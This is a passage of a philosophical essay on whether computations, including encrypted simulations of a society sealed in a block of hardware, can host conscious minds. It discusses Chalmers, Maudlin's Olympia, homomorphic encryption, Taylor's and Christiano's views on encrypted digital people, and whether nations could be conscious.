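Some false implementations still meet Chalmers's conditions. One example is an object with three parts, each of which records the complete previous state of all three. Each part then holds enough information for a mapping to assign it whatever value the program requires. But the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. An object like this running at the speed of a brain would outgrow the universe within a second. Chalmers still thinks his definition should exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but he leaves the details to others.

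Chalmers's conditions may also be too strict. Many computers move data around in memory as space becomes free, so the baker's neurons might have no fixed region of their own. Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition, in which the hardware implements a more complicated program that keeps track of where everything is, and that program stands in the right mathematical relation to the society's. This seems sensible, but it reopens the question of how complicated a mapping may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a recent result by Sutter and colleagues that amounts to a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. If the translation between physical states and program states can be chosen freely enough, a system can pass causal and counterfactual tests for a program that it doesn't seem to run. Requiring separate regions limits that freedom, so relaxing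 the requirement for ordinary computers would allow more of these translations. A brick with encrypted states would make it even harder to decide how far to relax it.

Chalmers accepts that one object can run several programs and so may have several minds, as a brick full of inhabitants must. Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation also allow a single system to implement quite different complex automata at the same time, and so to have minds that nobody intended. He regards such cases as a reason to doubt that running a program is enough for a mind. Someone who accepts the extra minds need only accept that the brick's builders might not know about all the minds in it.

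### Does a program need a reader?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner presents a new form of Searle's claim. He argues that physical processes are continuous and contain no symbols until somebody divides them into a finite alphabet. In his view, only an agent who already has experiences can do this, so computation depends on consciousness and can't create it. Lerchner says his findings don't represent his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

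Lerchner's example is a voltage that rises and falls. It can be read as Beethoven's Fifth under one code, as the same music backwards and upside down under a second, and as a list of share prices under a third. Nothing in the voltage makes any of these readings more correct than the others. If a pain in the brick existed only under a code, it would come and go with the code, which pains don't do. So this argument implies that there is no society in the special brick, not that there is also one in the clay.

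*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) connects Lerchner's view with work by Spencer and colleagues, who also hold that computation requires an observer's interpretation. It adds Ganesh's argument about why the opposite view looks so well supported. In all the available data, the right computation and the right physical conditions occur together, and nobody can measure consciousness directly to separate their effects. A careful investigator would then attribute consciousness to the computation without any evidence that favours it. This is a fair warning, but if the two always occur together, the data don't favour the physical conditions either.

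Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai reply to Lerchner in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They agree that labels depend on an observer, since an engineer may call a high voltage 1 or 0. But whether that voltage opens the next gate doesn't depend on the label. Beethoven's Fifth and the share prices are readings of one series of voltages, while a working circuit also has definite responses to voltages it never received. Unlike a label, a claim about which parts affect which can turn out to be false, because somebody may change one part and find that the predicted effect doesn't follow.

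*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a device that is an AND gate or an OR gate depending on who uses its output. Suppose the device produces a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means 1, it computes AND. If high means 0, it produces a 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. Swapping the labels throughout the block would turn every AND into an OR without changing which voltages cause which. A functionalist who cares about the pattern of causes will therefore find the same simulated baker under both descriptions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated brains. If a mapping is arbitrary, nothing in it responds lawfully when someone intervenes on the thing it supposedly simulates.

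Ma and Kanai concede that before anybody can test which parts of a brick affect which, someone has to decide where the brick ends, what its parts are and which changes to consider. Lerchner can say that this is alphabet-making again. Ma and Kanai answer that such choices predict the results of experiments and can be wrong. The answer seems right, just as a surveyor's choice of contour lines doesn't create the hill. But it shows only that a brick can have a definite computational structure. Ma and Kanai don't claim to have shown that any such structure is enough for experience, or that a digital machine could have the right one.

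The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* objects that computation is a fuzzy property of our descriptions, whereas experience isn't fuzzy. But experience may be fuzzy too. There may be no exact moment when a person falling asleep stops having experiences, just as there may well be no exact limit on how late a signal can arrive before the brick counts as running a slightly different program.

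### Olympia

So far the defence of premise 1 has relied on what an object would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin (1989) argues in *Computation and Consciousness* that this can't make the difference between a conscious system and an unconscious one.

Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara. If running some program is enough to have a toothache, Klara runs that program. The machine could be clockwork and as large as the solar system. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin works out which trough Klara visits at each step of one particular run and what it does there. He then rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. When Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second one at the later point in the row and connects the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same amount of water.

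An arm can now imitate the run by travelling along the row once, filling some troughs from a hose and knocking the plugs out of others. It makes every change that Klara would have made, in the right order. But it would do the same if the troughs had started with different contents, so on its own the arm is hardly computing anything.

Maudlin then adds a copy of Klara for each step and stops each copy with a piece of wood between its gears, frozen in the state Klara would have reached. A chain links a float in each trough to the wood in the corresponding copy. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move, the chain would pull out the wood, and that copy would take over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole apparatus Olympia. It would respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it runs Klara's program. But in the run it was built for, the arm carries out every step,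 and no float or gear moves.

Maudlin uses Olympia to bring three claims into conflict.

1. Running the right program is enough to produce a particular experience.
2. Nothing is conscious unless it performs a nontrivial computation.
3. A system's experience during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

According to claim 1, Olympia has a toothache. According to claim 2, the arm would have no toothache without the copies. But the copies do nothing during the run, so the physical activity is the same with or without them. Claim 3 then implies that the experience is the same too. Maudlin keeps claim 3 and gives up claim 1.

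Someone could reply that the activity does differ, because Olympia would have behaved differently in other circumstances. Maudlin compares the case to a pinball table where the ball always follows the same path. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes what would happen after a different launch, but not how this ball rolls.

The other option is to give up claim 3, but Maudlin makes this look hard to accept. Suppose somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy. If the wood came out, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. The toothache would have to vanish because of metal that never touches anything. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. At some point they become too weak to pull out the wood, and the toothache would have to stop, although the arm moves just as before.

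Integrated information theory similarly implies that a silent neuron matters as long as it could have fired, so its proponents also have reason to reject claim 3. But Maudlin's examples also threaten Chalmers's reply to Putnam. If idle parts can't affect consciousness, it is unclear why unrealised possibilities should distinguish a mind from a rock. Klein (2019) also sees an important connection between Maudlin's work and arguments that almost any complex object runs almost any program.

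In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than that every object runs every program. He argues that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the sequence of states that a given program goes through in one run. If what would have happened is irrelevant to experience, that sequence may be all that a computer contributes to experience, and the rock goes through it too. Reducing Suffering replies by asking why those other processes couldn't also give rise to minds. It concedes that any physical process can count as somebody's mind under some interpretation, and proposes caring about the processes that fit such an interpretation most saliently. This may be a workable rule for deciding what to care about, but it doesn't answer Bishop, because salience depends on the observer.

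Another reply, in *Conscious Computations*, is that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the computation that actually takes place. The distinction is useful here because in Olympia, the parts that carry out the computation are separate from those that would have handled other cases, while in an ordinary brick they are mostly the same parts. The circuit that updates one of the baker's neurons at noon is the same one that would have updated it differently if she had smelled smoke. Maudlin ends by suggesting that, for intelligence at least, the physical activity in a system must directly support the relations that make up its program, a condition the brick can meet even if Olympia can't.

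The condition still involves unrealised possibilities, though. A gate that turns a 1 into a 0 would also have turned a 0 into a 1. If an engineer removes the second capacity because this run never uses it, the gate produces a 0 whatever it receives, so its input no longer affects its output. Even a single causal link therefore seems to involve what would have happened otherwise. Maudlin argues persuasively that we can ignore remote machinery that never does anything, but he gives less reason to ignore what an active part would have done with a different signal.

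### Recordings, replays and tables

Suppose the builders save the complete state of the society at every tick for a year and put the recording in a drawer. None of the saved states causes the next, so the recording doesn't run the society any more than Rich's sheet of paper does.

They could replay the year by copying each saved state, in order, into the memory of the original brick. The memory would pass through the same states as the first time, but no state would produce the next one, because each is copied from the drawer. If an outsider changed the memory at noon to put the baker's hand on a hot stove, in a live run she would snatch it away and remember the burn. In the replay, the next saved state would overwrite the change and she would go on kneading.

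Ma and Kanai exclude recordings and replays for this reason, and Chalmers says that a videotape of his life would not be a cognitive system. Maudlin's claim 3 is also compatible with excluding replays, because copying a stored state is a different physical activity from computing the next one, even if the memory looks the same at each moment. If these writers are right, replaying the worst day of the baker's life does her no further harm. Wiping the recording kills nobody, although it might destroy the only means of restarting a society that has stopped.

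A stored table of states is harder to dismiss. A machine using this table looks up the society's whole next state, whereas Block's machine looks up what to say. The table has a row for every possible state, and the machine copies that state's successor into memory, then looks up the successor's row. It gives the correct result when the baker touches the hot stove, because the table has a row for that state.

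Taken literally, Chalmers's definition seems to imply that this machine runs the society, since its memory has a region for every part of the program and every transition is correct. He suggests also requiring a uniform mechanism, which would probably exclude the machine. The table would in any case be far too large to build, like Block's list.

A programmer could also use smaller tables, replacing the circuits for one simulated neuron with a table of its responses, then doing the same for larger groups of neurons. An AND gate is equivalent to a table with four rows, so a functionalist can hardly object to all tables. But as the tables grow, stored results replace more of the interactions between parts. It is hard to say how large a table can get before the simulated person no longer has a mind.

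### Computing the year out of order

A computer can run a program with long interruptions, since each step still leads to the next however long the gaps are. Maudlin imagines a machine that takes one step every thousand years and lies in pieces for the other 999. He finds it very odd that such a machine could have an experience, but he can't turn that into a rational objection.

Running the months out of order is a different case. Suppose the builders use their recording to start the society at the beginning of July, run it to December, and then go back and run January to June. Both halves are live runs. In July the baker remembers the spring, although the builders have not yet rerun it. Her memories came from the recording, and so from the original spring. There is no obvious reason why July should be less vivid for her.

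But the builders could divide the year into days, then seconds, then single ticks. At single ticks, the machine loads a saved state, computes the next one and discards the result. Every transition follows the program's rules, but no causal chain is longer than one step, so the process is close to a replay. If an experience takes some minimum time to form, pieces shorter than that may contain no experience, but pieces only slightly longer would raise the same doubts.

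Anthony Aguirre's fable *A Simulacrum of Revenge* removes even these single steps. A djinn simulates a human down to his quantum state to make him suffer over and over. Calculating one moment after another is exhausting, but the djinn then discovers an equivalent method. It rewrites the quantum state as a sum of states with definite energies. Each of these changes so simply that the djinn can work out the human's condition at any time without calculating the times in between.

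The djinn begins to worry about whether the human suffers only a tenth as much if it calculates only a tenth of the moments. Perhaps the suffering happens during the enormous calculation that finds the energy states, or as soon as the djinn chooses the starting state. But if choosing the starting state is enough, then merely imagining a happier one would create a great deal of happiness, which seems like too much power for a djinn to have.

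The djinn can get some guidance from Chalmers's account. When it jumps straight to a later moment, no part of its calculation corresponds to one neuron setting off another in between. It may therefore get exactly the right results without having run the process that leads to them. But this also means that two mathematically equivalent ways of predicting a person can differ in whether they contain him.

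### The dust hypothesis

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) goes further than the djinn. A simulated copy of a man counts aloud while an experimenter outside computes the moments of his life in the wrong order and on scattered machines. The copy notices nothing unusual. This suggests that if scattered moments can make up his experience, the computers may be unnecessary. Events anywhere in space and time would be enough, so long as some description matches them to his successive states. On this view, the universe contains so many unrelated events, like specks of dust, that every possible life exists somewhere among them.

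The copy's report is poor evidence for this, because his program determines what he says. It makes him count calmly to the end in whatever order the machines compute his moments, and he would appear just as calm in a replay. The machines also computed each of his moments, and the experiment gives no reason to think that this computation was unnecessary.

The dust hypothesis is Putnam's argument applied to the whole universe, and it has the same weakness. Maudlin discusses a similar story by Arnold Zuboff, in which experimenters separate the neurons of a brain, give each one a cartridge that stimulates it at the right moment, and scatter them across the universe. Maudlin replies that the neurons no longer affect one another. If one hadn't fired, the others would have fired anyway, so they don't run the program that the brain ran. Egan's dust doesn't even have cartridges to make its parts act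 at the right moments.

People who reject any causal requirement can't use this reply, and on their view what happens to the brick hardly matters. If the dust contains every possible life, it contains the inhabitants' next moments whether or not the brick burns, along with every way their lives could go wrong. Burning the brick would therefore neither end the society nor expose it to harms that sparing the brick would prevent. However, the order we see around us is some evidence against this view. On any natural way of counting, far more arrangements of dust would continue a person's present moment with chaos than with order, so somebody made of dust should expect the room to dissolve within a second.

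## A society encrypted so that no outsider can read it

If the simulation were unencrypted, an outsider who traced the block's circuits could, with enough patience, work out what the simulated people were saying to each other. The builders can prevent this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The block would still compute the society, but its memory would look like random digits to anyone without the key. Even with a complete physical description of the block, an outsider could not in practice work out what was happening in the society, or whether the block contained one at all.

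### Computing with numbers nobody can read

A computer can process encrypted data without decrypting it, though an Intel engineer told Communications of the ACM that the idea is "nearly an oxymoron". A toy version of RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, shows how it can work.

The owner of some data picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, along with an exponent, e = 3. Anyone can then encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. So 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31.

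The owner sends 8 and 31, the encrypted forms of 2 and 4, to a hired computer to be multiplied. The computer divides the product, 248, by 33 and sends back the remainder, 17. To decrypt this, the owner raises 17 to the seventh power and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 8, the right answer to 2 × 4. The method works because a³ × b³ = (ab)³, so multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their product. In this case 8³ is 512, which also leaves a remainder of 17. The secret key is the exponent 7, which is easy to find for anyone who knows the two prime factors of 33. Anyone can factor 33, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

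This toy scheme can multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. If the computer adds 8 and 31, the encryptions of 2 and 4, it gets a remainder of 6 instead of 18, the encryption of 2 + 4. A scheme that can do both on encrypted bits can run any program. For bits, multiplication is the same as the logical operation AND, and addition (where 1 + 1 = 0) is the same as XOR, which gives 1 when its inputs differ. Engineers can build every digital circuit from these two operations and a constant 1. In 2009, the computer scientist Craig Gentry found the first scheme of this kind, called fully homomorphic encryption.

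Another weakness of the toy scheme is that it always turns 2 into 8, so a snoop could encrypt every likely number and compare the results. Full schemes mix a small random error into each encrypted value, so a single bit has an enormous number of possible encryptions. But the errors grow as the computer multiplies. *Hardware-Friendly Randomization* (2026) explains that encrypted data can go through only so many multiplications before either the owner decrypts them or the computer refreshes them by bootstrapping. To bootstrap, the computer runs the decryption procedure as another encrypted computation, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with less error. A sealed brick can't send its data out to be decrypted, so it has to bootstrap.

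At each step of the simulation, the block would turn one encrypted state of the society into the next. It can't read the encrypted values, so it can't use them to decide which calculations to skip. It performs the same operations in the same order whether the society is thriving or extinct. An outsider would therefore learn nothing about the society from the timing of the block's work or the heat it gives off.

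Computing on encrypted data is slow. *FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of 100 to 100,000 times, even for simple functions. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes tests of a Google tool that translates ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. A small network for spotting credit card fraud took two seconds on encrypted data, about 4,000 times longer than the half a millisecond it took on plain data. An encrypted recommendation program running on a graphics chip was only about 50 times slower than the unencrypted version on an ordinary processor. Encrypted language models still need seconds for each fragment of a word, even with several graphics chips.

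Computing on encrypted data is slow partly because the data is so bulky. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rosemary* that leading systems spend 71 to 85 per cent of their time moving data between storage and processor. Special hardware helps, and Intel claims that its Heracles chip does the underlying arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. Both processors were doing encrypted work, so the figures don't show how Heracles compares with unencrypted computing.

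With a slowdown of 4,000, a day in the town would take about eleven years outside, though the inhabitants wouldn't notice.

### The key in another galaxy

Aaronson's 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment that he credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone runs an encrypted simulation of a person's brain on a computer and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be shuffling gibberish. Does it still produce that person's consciousness?

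Aaronson considers the possibility, without claiming to know that it is correct, that a conscious thing must constantly turn microscopic quantum fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records, in a way that nobody can reverse. A brain's detailed behavior may depend on such fluctuations, but a digital computer's doesn't, because someone can predict it from the computer's 0s and 1s alone. If a simulated mind needed the fluctuations to be conscious, they would enter it unencrypted and leak information about it, so it could not be both conscious and perfectly hidden.

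But this condition would also exclude an unencrypted society on ordinary digital hardware, so it gives no reason to think that encryption makes the inhabitants any less likely to be conscious. Aaronson admits that he has no independent argument for the condition that he finds convincing, and that its appeal is that it would resolve many puzzles. He also accepts the awkward consequence that whether somebody is conscious today could depend on what happens billions of years from now, because that could determine whether a process is truly irreversible.

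### From an ordinary digital mind to an unreadable one

In October 2025 Jessica Taylor, who writes about artificial intelligence and philosophy, argued that if digital minds can be conscious, encrypted ones probably can be as well, even when no key exists anywhere. Her argument relies on these claims:

1. The complete physical state of the world settles what minds there are and what they experience.
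2. A digital computer can be conscious by running a suitable program.
3. Some homomorphic encryption is secure against any computer that physics allows, including quantum computers.
4. Encrypting a conscious program doesn't remove its consciousness if the key is close by.
5. Moving the key away doesn't remove it either.
6. Nor does destroying the key.

It follows that there could be conscious minds whose thoughts nobody could feasibly work out, even from a complete physical description of the world.

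Claim 1 requires only that physically identical worlds never differ in their minds, so it doesn't require consciousness to be physical. Seth and Godfrey-Smith dispute claim 2, which Taylor supports partly with Chalmers's replacement argument. Claim 3 is unproven because the security of these schemes depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which specialists believe but can't yet prove. If the specialists are wrong, outsiders could read the brick, but that wouldn't make its inhabitants any less conscious.

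For claim 4, Taylor compares encryption to a virtual machine, a program that makes one computer behave like another. She imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers while they work and decrypts only their finished reports, hoping to get the work without anyone experiencing it. Taylor finds it hard to believe this would succeed, especially if the reports included papers about consciousness. But a sensible report doesn't prove that a mind produced it, as Block's conversation machine showed.

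Claim 4 has better support than this. Encryption leaves the organisation of the program intact. In a scheme that encrypts one bit at a time, every bit that describes one of the baker's neurons still has its own encrypted counterpart in memory, and the brick still computes that counterpart's next value from the counterparts of the same neighbours. If the builders had published the encryption key, an outsider could replace one counterpart with an encryption of the opposite bit. The baker might then drop a loaf, although the outsider would never find out. The encrypted program therefore satisfies Chalmers's requirement that a system have separate parts which would have changed in the right way. We need the decryption key only to tell which encrypted values stand for 1 and which for 0. Unlike a mapping used to find a society in a lump of clay, this key is short, and the builders chose it before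 the society took its first step.

A supporter of integrated information theory could still reject claim 4 for a neuromorphic brick, because encryption would change which circuits affect which.

### What happens when the key is gone

Taylor defends claim 5 by imagining that someone moves the decryption key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. It would be strange if the inhabitants lost consciousness at some centimetre and regained it when someone brought the key back. The key also does nothing while the brick runs, so moving it changes nothing inside the brick.

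Claim 6 might seem harder, because once the key is destroyed, nobody can ever fetch it. Someone who thinks a mind needs at least a possible reader could draw the line here. On that view, if a ship carrying the only key sank, a whole town would stop having experiences, although every digit in the brick would be the same as if the ship had stayed afloat. Taylor adds that somebody might later guess the key. It is hard to believe that the guess would bring the town's consciousness back.

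The way these schemes work gives claim 6 some further support. Kun explains that a computer needs special evaluation keys to work on encrypted data, and that these keys are encryptions of the secret key or of something derived from it. The largest of the Google examples needs about 40 gibibytes of them. The encrypted brick has to keep such keys in its memory for as long as it bootstraps, so an encrypted copy of the secret key remains inside the brick even after every readable copy is burned. Nobody can read this copy, but it helps determine which decryption is correct, so the facts about the inhabitants don't have to depend on a distant object or an event long ago.

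### Alice goes in

Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a related case by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key for encrypting, but not the secret key for decrypting. She uploads her brain to a computer, destroying the original, and encrypts the emulation with the public key. The computer then simulates her reading the emails. If the emulation is conscious, Alice sees the emails in plain text. But she can't tell anyone outside what she has learned without breaking the encryption, which would take impossibly long. When a reader asked whether someone inside could signal to the outside through the timing of the computation, Aaronson replied that any scheme that allowed this would be insecure.

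The inhabitants of the brick all share one encryption, so they can read each other's letters and hear each other shout, but outsiders can't. A behaviourist who counts the inhabitants' behaviour towards one another would therefore have to count behaviour that no outsider could ever find.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Aaronson's post, denies that Alice would experience anything inside the encrypted computation. Kosoy holds that the universe runs a program only if, judging by what Alice knows about physics and mathematics, physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs. Without the secret key, Alice can't tell how her choices would affect the encrypted digits, so for her purposes the program isn't running. Kosoy allows that the answer might be different if Alice knew the key.

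This position is consistent, but it makes Alice's experience depend on whether she knows a particular number, the encryption key. Suppose she finds the key in her desk. On Kosoy's view, she might begin to have experiences only then, even though she had complained of headaches for years. It seems more natural to say that the brick was running her program all along and that she has now learned something about it.

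### Does the mind exceed physics?

Taylor thinks encrypted minds raise a problem about what the world is made of. The baker knows that her knees ache. By claim 1 the physical facts settle that they do, but no feasible calculation leads from those facts to the ache. In Taylor's words, the mind "exceeds physics", at least as far as knowledge is concerned. She then asks whether a feasible calculation could start from all the facts about reality, which might include more than the physical ones. This leads to a trilemma:

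- There is no such calculation, so the mind exceeds reality as well as physics.
- There is one, but it needs more computing power than physics allows. Reality would then be a more powerful computer than the physical universe, as it might be if our universe were a simulation. People could similarly use a quantum computer to crack the codes of creatures who lived in a simple simulated world.
- There is one that physics could carry out, because reality contains information that physics leaves out. For example, facts about minds might exist in their own right, alongside facts about particles.

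Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive. She thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems, although it would then be puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe with weaker computers. Either of the last two would make strict physicalism false, and she tentatively accepts that one of them is true.

A critic raised the example of a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks to someone. Calculating that appearance from the particles may be hopelessly difficult, yet nobody concludes that rainbows involve anything beyond physics. Taylor answered that it isn't clear whether the rainbow's appearance is that hard to calculate, and that if it is, the rainbow poses the same problem.

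The product of two huge primes determines which primes they are, even though finding them may take longer than the universe will last. Physicalists likewise claim that the physical facts determine the mental ones, but they needn't claim that anyone could work out the mental facts from the physical ones.

Taylor wants the calculation to be feasible because, when we see the result of an enormous computation, we assume that it took place somewhere, and she thinks the same should hold for experiences. The principle is reasonable, but the baker's ache doesn't depend on anyone decrypting the program. If the brick produces the ache at all, it does so by running the encrypted program forwards, which takes perhaps a few thousand times as much computation as running the plain one. Only an outsider trying to find out about the ache would need the enormous computation. So the first option seems harmless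 if we take it as a claim about what outsiders can work out. Taylor's argument still gives functionalists good reason to believe that a perfect physicist could examine the brick and miss the entire town inside it.

### Two towns in one set of digits

Encryption can also be used to argue against computed minds. The argument is strongest with a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message. For a message made of letters, the key is a list of how many places to move each letter forward in the alphabet. The encrypted word QRST could be PAIN, with shifts of 1, 17, 10 and 6, or CALM, with shifts of 14, 17, 7 and 7, and nothing in the four letters favours either reading.

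Suppose one key decrypted the encrypted brick's state into a town in agony and another decrypted it into a contented town. Nothing in the brick would make either key the right one. But whether people are in agony doesn't depend on which key somebody uses, so the brick's state can't determine what they feel. An unencrypted program is the special case in which the key changes nothing. If the argument works, no program can determine what anyone feels, and consciousness cannot be simulated.

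When a reader put a similar worry to Taylor, she replied that almost all short keys would decrypt the state to noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the town's state takes up a trillion bits and the key a million, so that there are 2^1,000,000 possible keys. Even if one string of bits in every 2^2,000,000 described a town, the chance that any wrong key would reveal a second town would be about 1 in 2^1,000,000. The second town would also have to develop sensibly from one tick to the next under the same key. Where the brick stores evaluation keys, a wrong key will generally fail to fit them.

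The one-time pad avoids these odds only because its key is as long as the message. The word PAIN comes as much from the list of shifts as from the ciphertext QRST. If a key may be as long as the town's whole history, the argument no longer has much to do with encryption and becomes Putnam's argument about the rock, which applies equally well to a clay brick.

The reply shows that an accidental second town is extremely unlikely, but not that it is impossible, and an opponent may say that one possible case is enough. A functionalist could answer that the brick would then contain both towns. The same would be true if the builders created the second town deliberately, though Taylor isn't sure they could. If the hardware really carried out every step of the town that each key revealed, the brick would contain two sets of people, and there would be no ambiguity about how either set felt.

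### A locked house

The inhabitants might themselves want encryption. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, worries in *Secure homes for digital people* that anyone who obtained a digital person's code could run any number of copies of her in horrible conditions.

He proposes giving her a virtual home where she controls what she sees and hears, chooses how messages from outside reach her, and can pause herself temporarily or permanently. A technique called indistinguishability obfuscation then combines her and the home into one program that still works but hides how it works. The program contains a secret key. At each step it checks its own signature on the saved state, decrypts the state, computes the next one, and encrypts and signs the result.

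The signature prevents outsiders from tampering with the simulation. With homomorphic encryption alone, an outsider who had the public key could add a fire to an encrypted town, though they couldn't see the effects. Christiano's program would reject the altered state because it would lack the signature.

The main obstacle is the extra computing that encryption requires. Christiano says that obfuscation slows a program down by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He would therefore obfuscate only a small controller and run most of the computation under homomorphic encryption, which he guesses will eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. It might be faster to have untrusted computers do the work and prove that they did it correctly, using methods tailored to hiding the state of a brain. He wouldn't be surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of 2, but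 he finds 10 or 10,000 quite plausible too. These are guesses about future cryptography, and their range is so wide that they give little indication of whether anyone would pay for the extra computing. Christiano expects that most digital people will never have this protection.

An attacker might break the cryptography of even a well-built home, or try trillions of malicious messages until one exposed a flaw in the software. He could also save a snapshot of the owner and try a billion different remarks on her, rewinding each time, until she gave the answer he wanted or agreed to hand over her code. Christiano would add a tamper-resistant device to prevent rewinding and copying. It would number and sign each new input, so that the home accepts each step only once.

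The inhabitants of a sealed brick receive no messages, so outsiders can't send them malicious ones. Whoever holds the brick could still destroy it, since even Christiano's scheme can't stop an operator from shutting a person down early. Encryption would also keep out anyone who wanted to help. If famine struck the town, no outsider would know, so the inhabitants would especially need something like the control in the home Christiano describes, which lets a person pause herself permanently.

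## Which thing has moral status, and on what grounds

If famine struck a town inside the brick, the victims would be the people who went hungry. But an outsider deciding whether to burn the brick could also ask whether she owes anything to the hardware, the program or the society as a whole.

### The brick as a container

Suppose the builders pause the society, move it to a new block and start it again there. The inhabitants carry on, and the old block is blank, so melting it would harm nobody. The hardware therefore seems to matter only because of the inhabitants it supports. Supporters of integrated information theory can't separate the inhabitants from the hardware so easily, because they hold that any conscious inhabitant is a part of the hardware.

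The program is also an unlikely candidate for moral status. Pains and plans belong to someone who is living through particular events, and a set of instructions doesn't live through anything.

The society's moral status is harder to dismiss. When people say that a famine was bad for a country, they usually mean that it was bad for the people there, which suggests that a society has no interests of its own. Suppose the builders moved each inhabitant to a separate block of computing matter with new neighbours. Everybody would survive, but the society would be gone. The inhabitants would have lost their friends and perhaps a way of life. There would be a further loss only if the society had interests of its own.

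### A nation arranged as a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes how a group of people might together make up one more mind. He first imagines a body that looks human but has a head full of little men. Lights show them what the senses are picking up, and a card on a bulletin board shows the system's current state. Each man has one simple job. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses output button 191 and replaces the card with an M. Together, the men carry out the same rules that take a particular person's mind from one state to the next.

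Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion when he was writing. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the current state to everyone, and the nation controls the artificial body for an hour. According to the simple functionalism Block is attacking, the system has the same mental states as the person it imitates. He doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system. He admits that grey tissue doesn't look like a promising place for experience either, but we know that brains can have experiences because we have brains ourselves, and we have no such knowledge about nations with radios.

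A billion inhabitants of the brick could do the same with simulated radios. A functionalist would then have to count a billion and one minds for that hour, although each participant would have only her own thoughts.

Putnam had already adopted a rule against such cases in *The Nature of Mental States*, when he still defended functionalism. He proposed that an organism can feel pain only if it has a certain kind of organisation, and that no such organism can be divided into parts that each have this kind of organisation themselves. He wanted to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel a single pain. His rule would allow the inhabitants of the brick to feel pain, but not their society. Under the exclusion rule in integrated information theory, the whole could be conscious and the inhabitants not.

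Block argues that Putnam's rule needs tightening. If it excludes only systems that can be divided entirely into parts that can feel pain, the Chinese system satisfies it, because its mechanical body has no mind. If it excludes systems with even one such part, a pregnant woman might not count as able to feel pain. Block therefore considers a version in which the parts with minds must not play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

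Block then offers a counterexample to this version. People smaller than our elementary particles live in a distant region of space where matter is infinitely divisible. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that they behave exactly like ordinary matter. A human colonist arrives, eats food grown from this matter and breathes air made of it. After a few years her body consists mostly of these ships and their crews, and it depends on the crews to function. Her nerves still work as before, and he thinks she can feel pain as well as she ever could. He concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole.

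This seems right, and it means that nobody can rule out a conscious society merely by pointing out that its members are conscious.

### Whether the society is a further subject

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that the United States may already be conscious as a whole. Materialists, in his sense, believe that a being is conscious because its matter is organised in the right way. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and they should accept that intelligent aliens could be too. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who look like woolly mammoths, win elections on Earth and love Shakespeare. Their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect knows anything about Shakespeare. If these aliens are conscious, then a being can be conscious even if its parts are animals with gaps between them.

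The United States also seems to have the features that materialists look for. It pursues goals, responds to threats and keeps track of its own condition, for instance by holding a census. Schwitzgebel thinks it does so at least as intelligently as a small mammal. Its members also exchange a great deal of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If only one three-hundredth of the stimulation reaching those cells counts as information from other people, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections.

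Schwitzgebel reports a suggestion from Chalmers, who didn't endorse it, about what the United States might lack. Its abilities may come mostly from the abilities of individual Americans and only slightly from the relations between them. An extreme example would be a mammoth with just two clever people in its head, talking to each other. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come mostly from one part of its brain, which then sends signals to the rest.

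François Kammerer's reply, *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), proposes a principle that would let materialists avoid concluding that the United States is probably conscious. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that the principle may still allow some existing groups to be conscious, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it seems ad hoc. The last objection is weaker if one is already confident that countries feel nothing, but Schwitzgebel argues that materialists haven't justified that confidence. He is unsure whether his argument is a reason to believe that the United States is conscious or to distrust general theories of consciousness.

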